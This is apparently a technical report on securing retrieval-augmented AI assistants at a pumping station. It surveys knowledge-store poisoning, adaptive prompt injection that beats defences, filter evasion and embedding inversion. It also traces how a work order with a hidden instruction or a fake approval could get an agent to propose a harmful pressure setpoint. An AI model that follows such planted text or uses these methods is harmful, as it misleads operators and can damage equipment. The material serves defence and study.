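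CorruptRAG-AK held up best in the benchmark. Its planted text calls the correct answer outdated and the false one current, which makes the genuine passage seem to support the false answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested this attack on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with one planted document per question. The store again held about 2.68 million passages, and the system retrieved ten. Korn used only the 921 questions for which the search normally found a correct passage, so the model usually had a genuine source to weigh against the false one.

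Korn's experiment is particularly useful because it separates retrieval from the model's compliance. Roughly:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer, given retrieval)

| Planted document | Retrieved | False answer when retrieved | False answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false passage | 61.5% | 52% | 33% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | About 100% | 83% | 83% |

The attack using the ordinary passage would have succeeded about 52% of the time if the search had always returned that passage. Better retrieval therefore accounts for roughly 19 of the 50 percentage points between the two attacks, and more persuasive text accounts for the other 31. This split is approximate because the questions where the search missed the ordinary passage may differ from the rest. Still, a single planted document can fool a fairly recent model most of the time, so the attacker doesn't need a majority of the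 documents.

The design of the system made a large difference. An agent that could search again and compare sources gave the false answer to 46% of the questions. A system that used code to examine about 2,600 passages per question gave it to 27%. Korn could not tell whether this system did better because it compared passages better or only because it read more genuine text alongside the false text. A fourth design, in which ten agents each read one passage and then debated, did worse than its reputation suggested. It gave the false answer to 52% of questions, and even without an attack it gave no definite answer to 41%.

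In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant a single document that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the attacker's new answer. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three question sets and four small open models. The test stores were small, with as few as 115 genuine passages, so the results are better evidence of how persuasive such a document is than of how easily a search would find it among millions of texts.

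Earlier attacks worked less well on real systems because the software may split a planted text across two passages, and because users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the questions reduced the success of existing attacks by a further 40% to 50%. They then trained a small language model to write planted texts that overcome both problems. During training, they cut each candidate text at a random point and rewarded the model according to the better of the two fragments. They also rewarded texts that worked for several wordings of the question.

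The resulting texts averaged 31 words, short enough for the remarks box on a work order. In a test with questions about the Harry Potter books, they succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best older attack. Rewording the questions reduced the success rate to 81%. The rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the attacker had never queried the target system.

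Resistance varies between models. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude was markedly harder to fool than the other models they tested. For the newest models, the clearest measurements are of resistance to injected instructions, and a model that ignores those may still repeat a false bearing limit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the models tested, but it resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker could use the full query budget.

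### Who can write to a twin's store

At the pumping station, the manuals come from equipment suppliers. An attacker who breaks into a supplier's download site could change one number in a manual and reach every customer that indexes that manual. Customers might not notice the change, because few people read a long manual in full, and those who do may not remember the old number.

Contractors write shorter documents, but they know the equipment and can guess what operators ask about it, which is nearly all the knowledge the PoisonedRAG attack requires. A contractor could use the same method by starting the remarks in a false work order with a likely question, such as "Can pump 2 run until the next shutdown?" The order would look slightly odd to a person, but the search software would score it as extremely relevant.

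Devices can also write to the store if the software indexes their names, alarm messages or logs. Somebody who can rename a sensor may then be able to add text without permission to upload documents. A name field might be too short for a useful lie, but a log message often has room for 31 words. In Hasan and colleagues' design, which records faults automatically, an attacker who falsified sensor readings could also create false precedents, though they would control the type of fault more than the wording.

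Ganie and colleagues analyse three ways of attacking an industrial store: instructions in a manual, plausible but wrong values, and passages stuffed with keywords to raise their rank. CLARITY rejects impossible settings before it writes them to a device. For example, it accepts only memory addresses between 1 and 65,534. A wrong address within that range would pass the check, and Ganie and colleagues name such plausible values as the main remaining risk. They did not carry out any of the attacks.

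No published test seems to have tried planting text in work orders or other maintenance documents. The experiments above mostly use encyclopedia articles, web pages, news stories and novels, and tests of filters have added medical, financial and legal texts. Success rates could be higher at a waterworks, because a language model's training data may include who runs a famous company but cannot include the history of pump 2. They could also be lower, because operators ask about particular situations, which are harder to predict than quiz questions, and the assistant's prompt includes live readings that may contradict the planted text.

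### Checking sources and reviewing documents

A supplier can digitally sign a manual so that the station's software can verify who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Ganie and colleagues recommend signatures together with a record of where each passage came from. A signature would stop an outsider from altering the manual undetected unless the outsider also stole the supplier's signing key, but it would not stop a contractor from signing a false work order in his own name.

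Knowing the source is still useful. The software could rank a manual above a work order when the two disagree, show the operator which document an answer relies on, and remove everything a dishonest contractor uploaded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences which survive determined attackers tend to use properties that attackers cannot easily change, such as the origin of the text.

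Scoring how far to trust each source could plausibly help detect planted documents, but good measurements are missing. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, included such a score in one test. They had assigned the sources themselves in a way that revealed which texts were planted, so they drew no conclusion about how well the score detects attacks. A real contractor would probably file many honest work orders before a false one.

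The station could also have someone review each document before the software indexes it. Most attack experiments start with the planted text already in the store, so they don't measure how much of it a reviewer would catch. That must depend on the type of text. A reviewer should notice a sentence addressed to an AI assistant, if it is visible in the file. *Machine Against the RAG* describes its optimised blocker documents as easy to detect. A false limit in ordinary English is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the true limit or look it up.

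The time an engineer needs to review documents depends on their length. An engineer can quickly read ten work orders, but not a new 254-page manual every week. One compromise would be for software to extract the limits and settings from each work order, compare them with the manual, and send the engineer only the mismatches.

### Filters

A filter removes suspicious retrieved passages before they reach the model. Many published filters appear to work extremely well, but Kumar and Sahaym suspected that these results were an artefact. PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. A filter could score well by detecting this repetition, even if it could not recognise false information.

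When only the repeated question was deleted from PoisonedRAG's own texts, the search still returned 93% of them for their target questions, so the deletion barely weakened the attack. Most of the filters did much worse on the edited texts.

| Filter | Planted texts missed, question included | Planted texts missed, question deleted | Genuine passages removed, question deleted | Time per question |
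|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (flags text that a language model finds unpredictable) | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGuard (compares the two halves of a passage, and the passage with the question) | 19% | 76% | 6% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGDefender (groups similar passages) | 5% | 17% | 12% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage (groups similar passages) | 0% | 7% | 15% | 0.1 seconds |
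| Contradiction check between passages | 94% | 87% | 39% | 7.3 seconds |

The times are for an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Perplexity fails to distinguish the planted texts because a language model wrote them, so another language model assigns them high probability.

TrustRAG's first stage looks best here, but it removed 67% of the genuine passages in a store of financial documents. It also missed 83% of the planted texts in a medical store after Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words. If a filter removed two thirds of the pumping station's manual, it would itself cause a fair amount of the harm an attacker intends.

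None of these edits required the attacker to query the filter. Kumar and Sahaym also built their own filter and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, using up to 500 queries per document. The filter let through 97.7% of the planted documents, so they do not recommend it.

The number of planted texts can matter as much as their wording. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that checks search scores for unusual patterns. With one planted text among five passages, the detector caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the model's answer contained the attacker's claim, but with five planted texts it caught none.

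After filtering, the complete version of TrustRAG resolves conflicts between the remaining passages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%, the best result of the seven defences. But it also lowered accuracy under one attack that had no effect on the undefended system, from 99% of questions answered correctly to 82%.

Dahal and Xiong compared individual answers with and without TrustRAG. On one set of 100 questions with one planted text each, TrustRAG removed the attacker's claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, so a simple word count showed no net benefit. When they read the 40 answers, they confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 11 answers as endorsing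 the false claim with TrustRAG and 35 without it.

The researchers also tested the easiest defence to add, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With this instruction, the model's endorsement of the false claim rose from 35% to 61%. The test used a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might respond better. But engineers should test such an instruction before relying on it.

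### Combining separate answers

In an ordinary RAG system, a single planted passage can influence how the model interprets all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by dividing the retrieved passages into groups. The model answers the question separately from each group, and the software combines the answers. If each of five passages forms its own group, one planted passage can corrupt only one of the five answers.

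In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the RobustRAG defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31% and CorruptRAG-AK's from 88% to 26%. It was less effective against one blocking attack, which still succeeded 53% of the time. RobustRAG also reduced accuracy from 99% to 84% on the questions where the attack had no effect without a defence.

The model also has to run several times per question. With the local model that Fasha and colleagues used for their water network, writing five reports one after another would take 75 to 150 seconds. Shorter answers would take less time, and a faster computer could generate them in parallel.

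At the pumping station, if five passages mention pump 2 but only the manual gives the bearing's real limit, the manual and the planted work order get one vote each. Combining answers works best for facts that appear in several independent documents, so it would protect answers about standard safety procedure better than answers about a particular bearing. An attacker who can upload five work orders could outvote the manual in either case.

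### Separating instructions from data

Two early defences against prompt injection try to restore the distinction between instructions and retrieved passages, which is lost when the software joins them into one prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that distinguish trusted text from the rest of the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model on that task. Both add little overhead because they lengthen the prompt only slightly.

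They are also weak against an adaptive attacker, who revises the planted text after seeing how the defended system responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an automated search of this kind succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. Human participants also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

More elaborate defences show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. Some defences that did very well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that Zhan and colleagues broke all eight published defences they tested, with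 success rates above 50%.

Adaptive attacks need feedback, which the station can limit. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. A contractor with no access to the chat page cannot see how the assistant responds to his work order. If the station uses a public model, he could test the attack on his own copy, but he would have to guess the rest of the prompt.

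Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop false facts. "The limit for this bearing is 7.5 millimetres per second" contains no instruction, so the software would correctly treat it as data, and the model could still repeat it. If the assistant cites its source, the operator can see that the figure comes from a work order and look up the limit in the manual. This check takes a minute or two and works however the planted work order is worded, as long as the manual is genuine.

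## Data leaks from retrieval data stores

The pumping station's engineers might add network diagrams, a printout of the PLC's program and the incident reports to its data store so that the assistant can answer harder questions. A contractor who can add work orders to the store may then be able to get these confidential documents out of it.

Previously, the diagrams were on an engineer's laptop, the program was on a maintenance computer and the incident reports were in a manager's folder, so a thief had to find each separately. With a retrieval data store, one search covers them all, and a thief can ask plain questions such as "Which computers can connect to the PLC?" The documents also reveal more together. A diagram gives the PLC's network address, the program shows which value sets the outlet pressure, and an incident report may mention that the low-pressure alarm failed its last test.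 This knowledge would help an intruder who was already in the control network, but it does not provide a way in.

### Four kinds of leak

An attacker who obtains an administrator's password, exploits a software flaw or steals a backup can copy the whole database. The copy usually includes the text of the passages, because RAG software often stores the text beside the embeddings so that it can be added to the prompt.

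An attacker needs only the chat page to extract data through the assistant's answers. The assistant retrieves a passage that the attacker has no right to read and repeats it. The attacker gets a few passages at a time, and the questions appear in the station's logs if it keeps them.

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. It matters when an attacker has the embeddings but not the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup where this could happen, in which the owner keeps the documents and sends only embeddings to a hosting company, whose server returns the ID of the best-matching document.

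When membership inference is applied to a data store instead of a training set, it reveals only whether the store contains a certain document. That alone can leak sensitive information, for example if the document is a report on a contamination incident that the utility has never made public.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Many people assume that embeddings are safe to expose because they are only numbers, as Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, point out. Morris and colleagues tested this assumption with a method called Vec2Text. If *e* is the stolen embedding and φ is the embedding model, the attacker looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to *e*:

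x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A trained language model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one.
3. A second trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
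4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings stop getting closer.

To train the two models, the attacker needs many texts with their embeddings, but these can be public texts that the attacker has embedded.

| Embedding model and text | Length | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model; Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92% | 99 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002; web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
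| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002; web passages | About 81 tokens | 8% | 84 |

These 2023 results required 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept in each round. With only one candidate per round, the 92% fell to 40.6%. For longer passages, an overlap of 84 means that the attacker still got most of the words, even though only 8% were recovered exactly.

Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of clinical notes that had been cut to 32 tokens and contained invented names. They recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly. Some errors were small, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". A similar error in the text recovered from a maintenance record could cause the attacker to misidentify a pump.

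A later reproduction, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), got similar results after one round of correction. Its word overlap was 79 on the Wikipedia passages (80 in the original) and 71 on the short web passages (77 in the original).

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to two newer commercial models. They assumed that the attacker has the stolen embeddings, knows which model produced them and can send that model new texts. All the test texts were 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

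| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The attack used at most five rounds of correction and one candidate per round. An attacker who used more rounds or candidates might do better, so these figures don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which is within reach of a small company.

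Health questions may have been easier to recover because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Maintenance records are also repetitive and might be just as easy, but neither study tested them. Elaasar and Lopes also did not test how well an attacker could guess the text without the embedding, so predictable wording may explain some of the attack's success. They did not measure how often the attack recovered numbers, which matter more in a list of pressure limits than in a question about symptoms.

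Manual passages are probably harder to reconstruct than work orders because they are longer. CLARITY's passages are 512 tokens long, while the longest texts that Morris and colleagues tried were 128 tokens. At that length, their word overlap for news articles had already fallen to 51.5. An attacker might recover only the gist of a manual page, which the manufacturer may publish anyway, but nearly all of a contractor's two-line remark.

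Short records also make it easy to check guesses. Suppose a stored passage reads only "High-pressure trip: 7.0 bar" and the attacker knows the format of these records. The attacker can embed the same text with each of the 51 values from 5.0 to 10.0, in steps of 0.1, and see which embedding matches the stored one. Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof that the text is right, because two texts almost never share an embedding.

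### How much access inversion requires

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) uses a general language model to search for matching text, so the attacker does not have to train a new model for each embedding model. The method recovers the key meaning, but the attacker must still be able to query the embedding model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews attacks that do not need these queries, and one that uses related search results to help reconstruct each text.

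Raelijohn and colleagues compared the published methods and found that all need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. The reconstructions get worse with less access. One method that needs only a small leaked set scored about 0.22 out of 1 for word overlap on a set of questions and answers embedded with an OpenAI model.

The station could keep the name of its embedding model secret, but Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify it from search results. The attacker sends odd queries, such as random letters or "Short answer only", and runs them through several candidate models on a copy of the same documents. For each candidate, the attacker compares the set of documents *A* that the system returned with the candidate's set *B*:

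J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If both sets contain the same five documents, J is 1. If they share only four, the two sets contain six different documents in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67, and the attacker rules out that candidate. This works when the documents are public and the real model is on the attacker's list. The pumping station's incident reports are not public, so an outsider could not run the comparison, although a former employee might remember the model's name.

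Embeddings can therefore leak sensitive data, although they reveal less than the text does. Morris and colleagues conclude that owners should protect embeddings as carefully as the raw data.

### An operator and a contractor ask the same question

An operator and an outside contractor both ask the assistant why pump 2 keeps shutting itself off. The software searches the same index for both and can fit three passages in the prompt. The similarity scores below are invented.

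| Passage | Similarity | Contractor may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report on last month's shutdown | 0.91 | No |
| PLC program, shutdown conditions | 0.88 | No |
| Notes on the control network | 0.84 | No |
| Pump manual, motor protection | 0.81 | Yes |
| The contractor's own work order | 0.78 | Yes |
| Pump manual, restarting the pump | 0.75 | Yes |

The operator should get the top three passages. If the software doesn't enforce permissions, the contractor gets them too, and the assistant may quote the PLC's program to him.

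If the software ranks all the passages before removing those he may not read, it removes all of the top three. The assistant then has no passages to answer from, even though the manual could have helped. The empty result also suggests to him that the station has confidential documents on the subject. If the software instead removes the forbidden passages before ranking, the bottom three go into the prompt and he gets a useful answer.

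In *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, the blogger Eric (2026) demonstrates the difference in a small experiment with real embeddings. He wrote refund policies for two imaginary tenants, Alpha and Beta, and asked a question on Alpha's behalf. (A tenant is a customer or organisation that shares a system with others.) Without a filter, Beta's policy came first, with a similarity of 0.805 against 0.716 for Alpha's. A filter inside the search query removed Beta's policy, and Alpha's came first. However, permission filters do not block false documents that a reader is allowed to see. When Eric planted a false policy under Alpha's own name, it scored 0.783 and outranked the real one.

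If the engineers put all the passages in the prompt and instruct the model not to show certain ones to contractors, those passages stay confidential only if the model follows the instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adaptive attackers usually defeat simple prompt defences. Leaving the restricted passages out of contractors' prompts is safer, because the model cannot repeat a passage it never received.

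The filter also depends on knowing who is asking. The software must take the contractor's identity from his login, since he could change anything that his browser sends. Many assistants search the database through a single account for all users, so the database cannot distinguish him from the operator and the software has to add the right filter to every search. One new feature without the filter could expose the whole store. The contractor can also read the contents of a confidential incident report if the assistant uses it to write a weekly summary and the software saves that summary as an ordinary document.

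### Finding out that a document exists

Suppose the contractor asks the assistant whether the station has filed a complaint about his work. He learns that the complaint exists if the assistant replies "You do not have permission to see that document," but learns much less if it replies "I found nothing on that." Filtering documents by permission before ranking them makes it easier to give the same reply whether or not a complaint exists.

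Other clues are harder to remove. Eric lists the number of results, the response time, differences in scores and gaps in the results. An attacker who already has a copy of a document could also test whether it is in the data store by asking the assistant about details that appear nowhere else. Palanisamy and colleagues include membership inference among the main attacks on RAG systems, but how well it works on engineering records is an open question. It should be easiest with an unusual document, because the assistant could not have got the details from another source.

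### Deleted documents that remain searchable

Suppose a contractor uploads a report that contains the password for remote maintenance. An engineer notices the mistake on Monday and deletes the file. If the software rebuilds the index only on Sundays, the assistant can still find the passage and give out the password for six more days.

Eric found the same problem in an earlier experiment, where the model kept reading withdrawn documents until he rebuilt the collection. The original file is only one of several copies, and the passage, its embedding, the keyword index, saved answers and backups may each need to be deleted separately. Permissions can also become outdated. If the index copies a document's access list once a week, a contractor whose job ended on Monday may still be able to search that document on Friday.

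The software can record which file each passage came from and delete the passages along with the file. The engineer can then search for an unusual phrase from the report to check that its passages are gone. She should still change the password, since somebody may already have read it.

### Stores split between a site and the cloud

Palanisamy and colleagues distinguish systems that keep everything in the cloud, systems that run on local devices, and hybrids. Local devices have limited memory and computing power, which restricts the size of the index and the model, so it is attractive to search locally and send the results to a larger model in the cloud.

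With that arrangement, the database stays at the pumping station, but every retrieved passage leaves the station in a prompt. Over a year, the cloud provider might receive much of the store, a few passages at a time. The prompts also contain the operators' questions, and anyone who read a month of questions about pump 2 would infer that the pump has a problem.

If the text stays on site and only the embeddings are stored in the cloud, the company hosting the database doesn't receive the documents, but anyone who steals the embeddings can try to reconstruct the text from them. If a cloud service also computes the embeddings, that service still receives the full text.

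### The breach of Qdrant's cloud

Qdrant, a German company, makes a widely used open-source vector database and runs it for customers in the cloud. On 6 December 2026, Antipov reported in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* the contents of a notice the company had sent its customers.

Qdrant confirmed that intruders had administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. They had used stolen credentials intended for automating internal operations, and then obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. The intruders had been inside since late November, but Qdrant's security team first noticed suspicious activity on 3 December. The intruders kept interfering after they were discovered. That afternoon, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console and other services for 45 minutes.

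The intrusion potentially exposed the information in customers' databases, but the investigation had not established that anyone extracted it. The intruders could also read the user directory. Qdrant did not log that kind of access, so it could not rule out that they had copied names and email addresses. The number of affected customers was unknown.

Qdrant replaced the stolen credentials, restricted network access and expanded its logging. It advised customers to replace their access keys and check their databases for unexpected changes. Checking for changes matters for a digital twin because an intruder who can write to the database can plant documents as well as steal them.

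Qdrant's status-page notice *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work in a German data-centre region on the evening of 6 December. Each database would be unavailable for up to an hour while the company replaced the underlying machines. Qdrant posted a similar notice for a region in Southeast Asia. Neither notice mentions the breach, so it is unclear whether the work was part of the response.

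Nothing in Antipov's report suggests that the intruders inverted embeddings. They may not have needed to, since a vector database can also hold the original passages, as he notes.

### Flaws in vector databases and the software around them

A site that runs its own database avoids this kind of breach but has to deal with flaws in the software itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one in Qdrant's software. A user with read-only access could choose which file the database wrote its log to, and so add text to other files on the machine. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10. It affects versions from 1.9.3 up to, but not including, 1.16.0, which fixed it.

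According to PT Security's *Qdrant · Qdrant · CVE-2026-25628*, an attacker could in some cases use the flaw to run code, but Qdrant's own cloud was not vulnerable. Even if the station gave its assistant a read-only key as a precaution, an attacker who stole it could still have changed files on the server.

The database's key can also leak from another program. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* describes a flaw in AnythingLLM, an open-source program for building RAG assistants. Before version 1.10.0, anyone could get the key to its Qdrant database from a setup page without logging in. An attacker with the key could access the database directly, bypassing all of the assistant's permission checks. PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed attacks.

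### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | Leak it reduces | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on each document, applied before ranking | Disclosure through answers | Theft by anyone who reaches the database directly |
| A separate database and key for each tenant | Disclosure to other tenants | Disclosure between people in the same organisation |
| Encryption of disks and network traffic | Theft of a disk, or eavesdropping | Theft through a running database, and all disclosure through answers |
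| Local hosting | Theft from a hosting company | Theft through local flaws, and disclosure to local users |

If the operator and the contractor belong to the same tenant, tenant separation does not keep them apart. The station could make contractors a separate tenant, with a second database containing only manuals and work orders. A missing filter would then expose much less. However, the station would have to keep two copies of each shared document and update or delete both.

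Qdrant encrypts all the storage in its cloud, and premium customers can supply their own keys. But a running database has to decrypt the data to search it, so an intruder with enough access to the running system may be able to read the data too. Methods for searching encrypted data exist, but Palanisamy and colleagues find that they scale poorly.

Some defences protect the embeddings themselves. Morris and colleagues added small random changes, or noise, to each number in an embedding. At one noise level, this cut the quality of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original score and made the search results only about 2% worse. They present it as a defence against naive attacks, but an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might recover more.

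Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this has no effect in practice. If the secret number is 5, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. An attacker can divide by that length to recover (0.6, 0.8) without knowing the secret in advance.

When a data store is hosted locally, the station's staff have to secure it. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* explains that access keys, encrypted connections and audit logs are on by default in its cloud, but that owners of self-hosted databases must configure them. A small waterworks that moves its store out of the cloud without configuring these protections could make it less secure.

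The engineers can also leave documents out of the data store. The assistant does not need the network diagrams to explain a worn bearing, and the few people who do need them can open the files directly. The diagrams could still leak from an engineer's laptop, but a thief who copied the data store would not get them.

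## From a compromised AI component to a physical effect

An attacker who has falsified the wear estimate or planted a work order has not yet damaged a pump. Physical harm requires four conditions:

1. The attacker changes an output of an AI component.
2. A person or a program accepts the false output.
3. The resulting action reaches the equipment and lasts long enough to matter.
4. Independent protections fail to prevent the harm.

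Leaving something undone also counts as an action, since a worn bearing left in service can wreck a pump as thoroughly as a bad command. The chance of harm is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given" and each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(harm) = P(changed) × P(accepted | changed) × P(reaches equipment | accepted) × P(not stopped | reaches equipment)

With invented values of 10%, 50%, 90% and 1%, the chance of harm is 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. But if the protection relies on a sensor whose readings the attacker has falsified, the last value might be 90% instead of 1%, which would raise the chance of harm to about 4%.

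### What can break each condition

A false output leads to a physical effect only if it is wrong enough to change a decision. The planned shutdown at the pumping station is 21 days away, and the true wear estimate for pump 2 is 18 days. Raising the estimate to 20 days would not change the maintenance decision, but raising it to 22 would suggest that the bearing can wait until the shutdown.

The output often has to pass a check before anyone accepts it. For example, a program can simulate a proposed action on the twin before allowing it. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia (2026) measured how such a check performs when an attacker has falsified the data behind it. The experiment used a simulated electricity grid with 26 solar installations. The grid operator limits their exports to keep the voltage below 105% of its nominal value. When someone asks to relax a limit, a twin of the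 grid computes the resulting voltage and approves or rejects the request.

The attacker knew the operator's model and falsified the data that the solar installations reported. The twin approved 95% of the unsafe requests despite running standard tests for bad data, whereas it would have rejected 99% of them without the attack. These were hard cases because every request brought the voltage close to the limit.

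A second check used four smart-meter readings that the attacker could not alter. It added the twin's predicted rise to the voltage at each meter, compared the total with the limit, and then tried a fraction of the requested change. This cut approvals of unsafe requests to 3.1%, but the check also rejected 22% of safe requests. When the attacker targeted the new check, it approved 87% of unsafe requests. The check still predicted the rise from the output that the solar installations reported, so part of its input came from the attacker. After Qianxue Xia corrected this, approvals of unsafe requests under targeted attack fell to 20%.

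An accepted command may still have no lasting effect. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of attacks on a real PLC, points out that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or it may not be enough to sustain a physical condition. At the pumping station, if an intruder writes a new speed for pump 2, the PLC could overwrite it a moment later when it recalculates the speed from the outlet pressure. A new setpoint lasts because the PLC works to maintain it.

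Protections guard only against the dangers their designers anticipated. The station's safety instrumented system stops the pumps at 7 bar, but it does not monitor the bearings or act on low pressure. An attacker who has read the PLC's program and the safety settings could choose a setpoint of 6.8 bar, which might burst an old main without triggering the shutdown. In the grid experiment, a safety margin of 0.5% still let through 71% of the unsafe requests, because the attacker knew the margin and aimed just inside it.

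### Three routes at the pumping station

| | False display | False forecast | Harmful setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The estimated pressure on the hill | The wear estimate for pump 2 | The agent's function call |
| Who accepts it | An operator | A maintenance planner | An operator, or only software if the agent can write to the PLC |
| Possible harm | A burst main | A failed bearing | A burst main |
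| Time needed | Minutes | Weeks | Minutes |
| Twin needs command access | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the twin also estimates the pressure at the houses on the hill, where there is no sensor. The true pressure is 2 bar, but an attacker makes the screen show 1 bar. To help the residents, an operator raises the outlet setpoint from 5.2 to 6.2 bar, which is too high for one of the older mains. The twin sent no command, and the operator used her legitimate access.

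She would be more likely to notice a false outlet pressure, because the SCADA screen shows that reading separately. She has only the twin's estimate for the hill, although she could phone a resident and ask about the taps. Voas and colleagues observe that controlling an object through its twin hides details that people may be unable to manage. This is usually intended, but it leaves the operator fewer details that might contradict a false display.

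In the second route, the attacker changes the wear estimate from 18 days to 200, and the planner cancels the repair. The attacker then has to stay hidden until the bearing fails, which gives staff many more chances to notice than a faster attack would. If, for illustration, routine checks had a 10% chance per day of exposing the problem, the attacker would have a 15% chance (0.9^18) of going unnoticed for 18 days. The damage may also be modest, since if another pump can take over, the town keeps its water and the utility only has to pay for a bearing.

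These two routes work even against a read-only twin, because a person takes the harmful step. The third route needs a path for commands, which an agent's tools can provide.

### How an agent's tools turn text into a command

At the pumping station, a planted instruction would become a change in pressure as follows:

1. The software gives the model a list of tools together with the retrieved passages, including a work order with a hidden instruction to raise the pressure.
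2. The model follows the instruction and writes a call to the setpoint tool, with the value 6.8.
3. The surrounding software checks the format of the call and runs the function under the agent's account.
4. The function places the proposal in the operators' queue. In a less careful design, it would write the value to the PLC.

Common standards make the last two steps easy to build. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a combination of OPC UA and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation, presents a machine's functions as methods that other programs can call. MCP gives language models a uniform way to call outside functions, which can include those methods.

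The attacker does not have to bypass any access control. The contractor who wrote the work order has no permission to propose a setpoint, but the agent does, and the call is made under the agent's identity. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that injected instructions can change which tools an agent uses, and in what order, without violating surface-level access controls. Anyone who can get text into the prompt can try to use the agent's permissions.

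How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only read the twin's state, the instruction can at worst produce bad advice. If it can propose setpoints, an operator still has to accept them. If it can write to the PLC, the attacker only has to get the model to follow the instruction. Credentials can also give the agent more power than its list of tools suggests. For example, if an engineer gives the agent an administrator's account for the queue of proposed setpoints, the agent could use a tool that runs general database commands to accept proposals as well as make them.

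Planted text can also imitate the approval that is meant to be a safeguard against it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, hides fake approvals, emergencies and supplier instructions in tickets and logs. Its scenarios keep the real policy information separate from the ticket text, so a note of approval in a ticket does not count as approval. A work order at the station might falsely state that the duty engineer has approved 6.8 bar. The software should look for that approval in the queue's own records, not in the work order.

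An AI component can have too much authority even if it doesn't use language. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a security agent that reads six packet counts from an industrial network and decides whether to reboot a live process. An attacker who could generate the right traffic might trigger an unnecessary reboot.

### Experiments with language models at the controls

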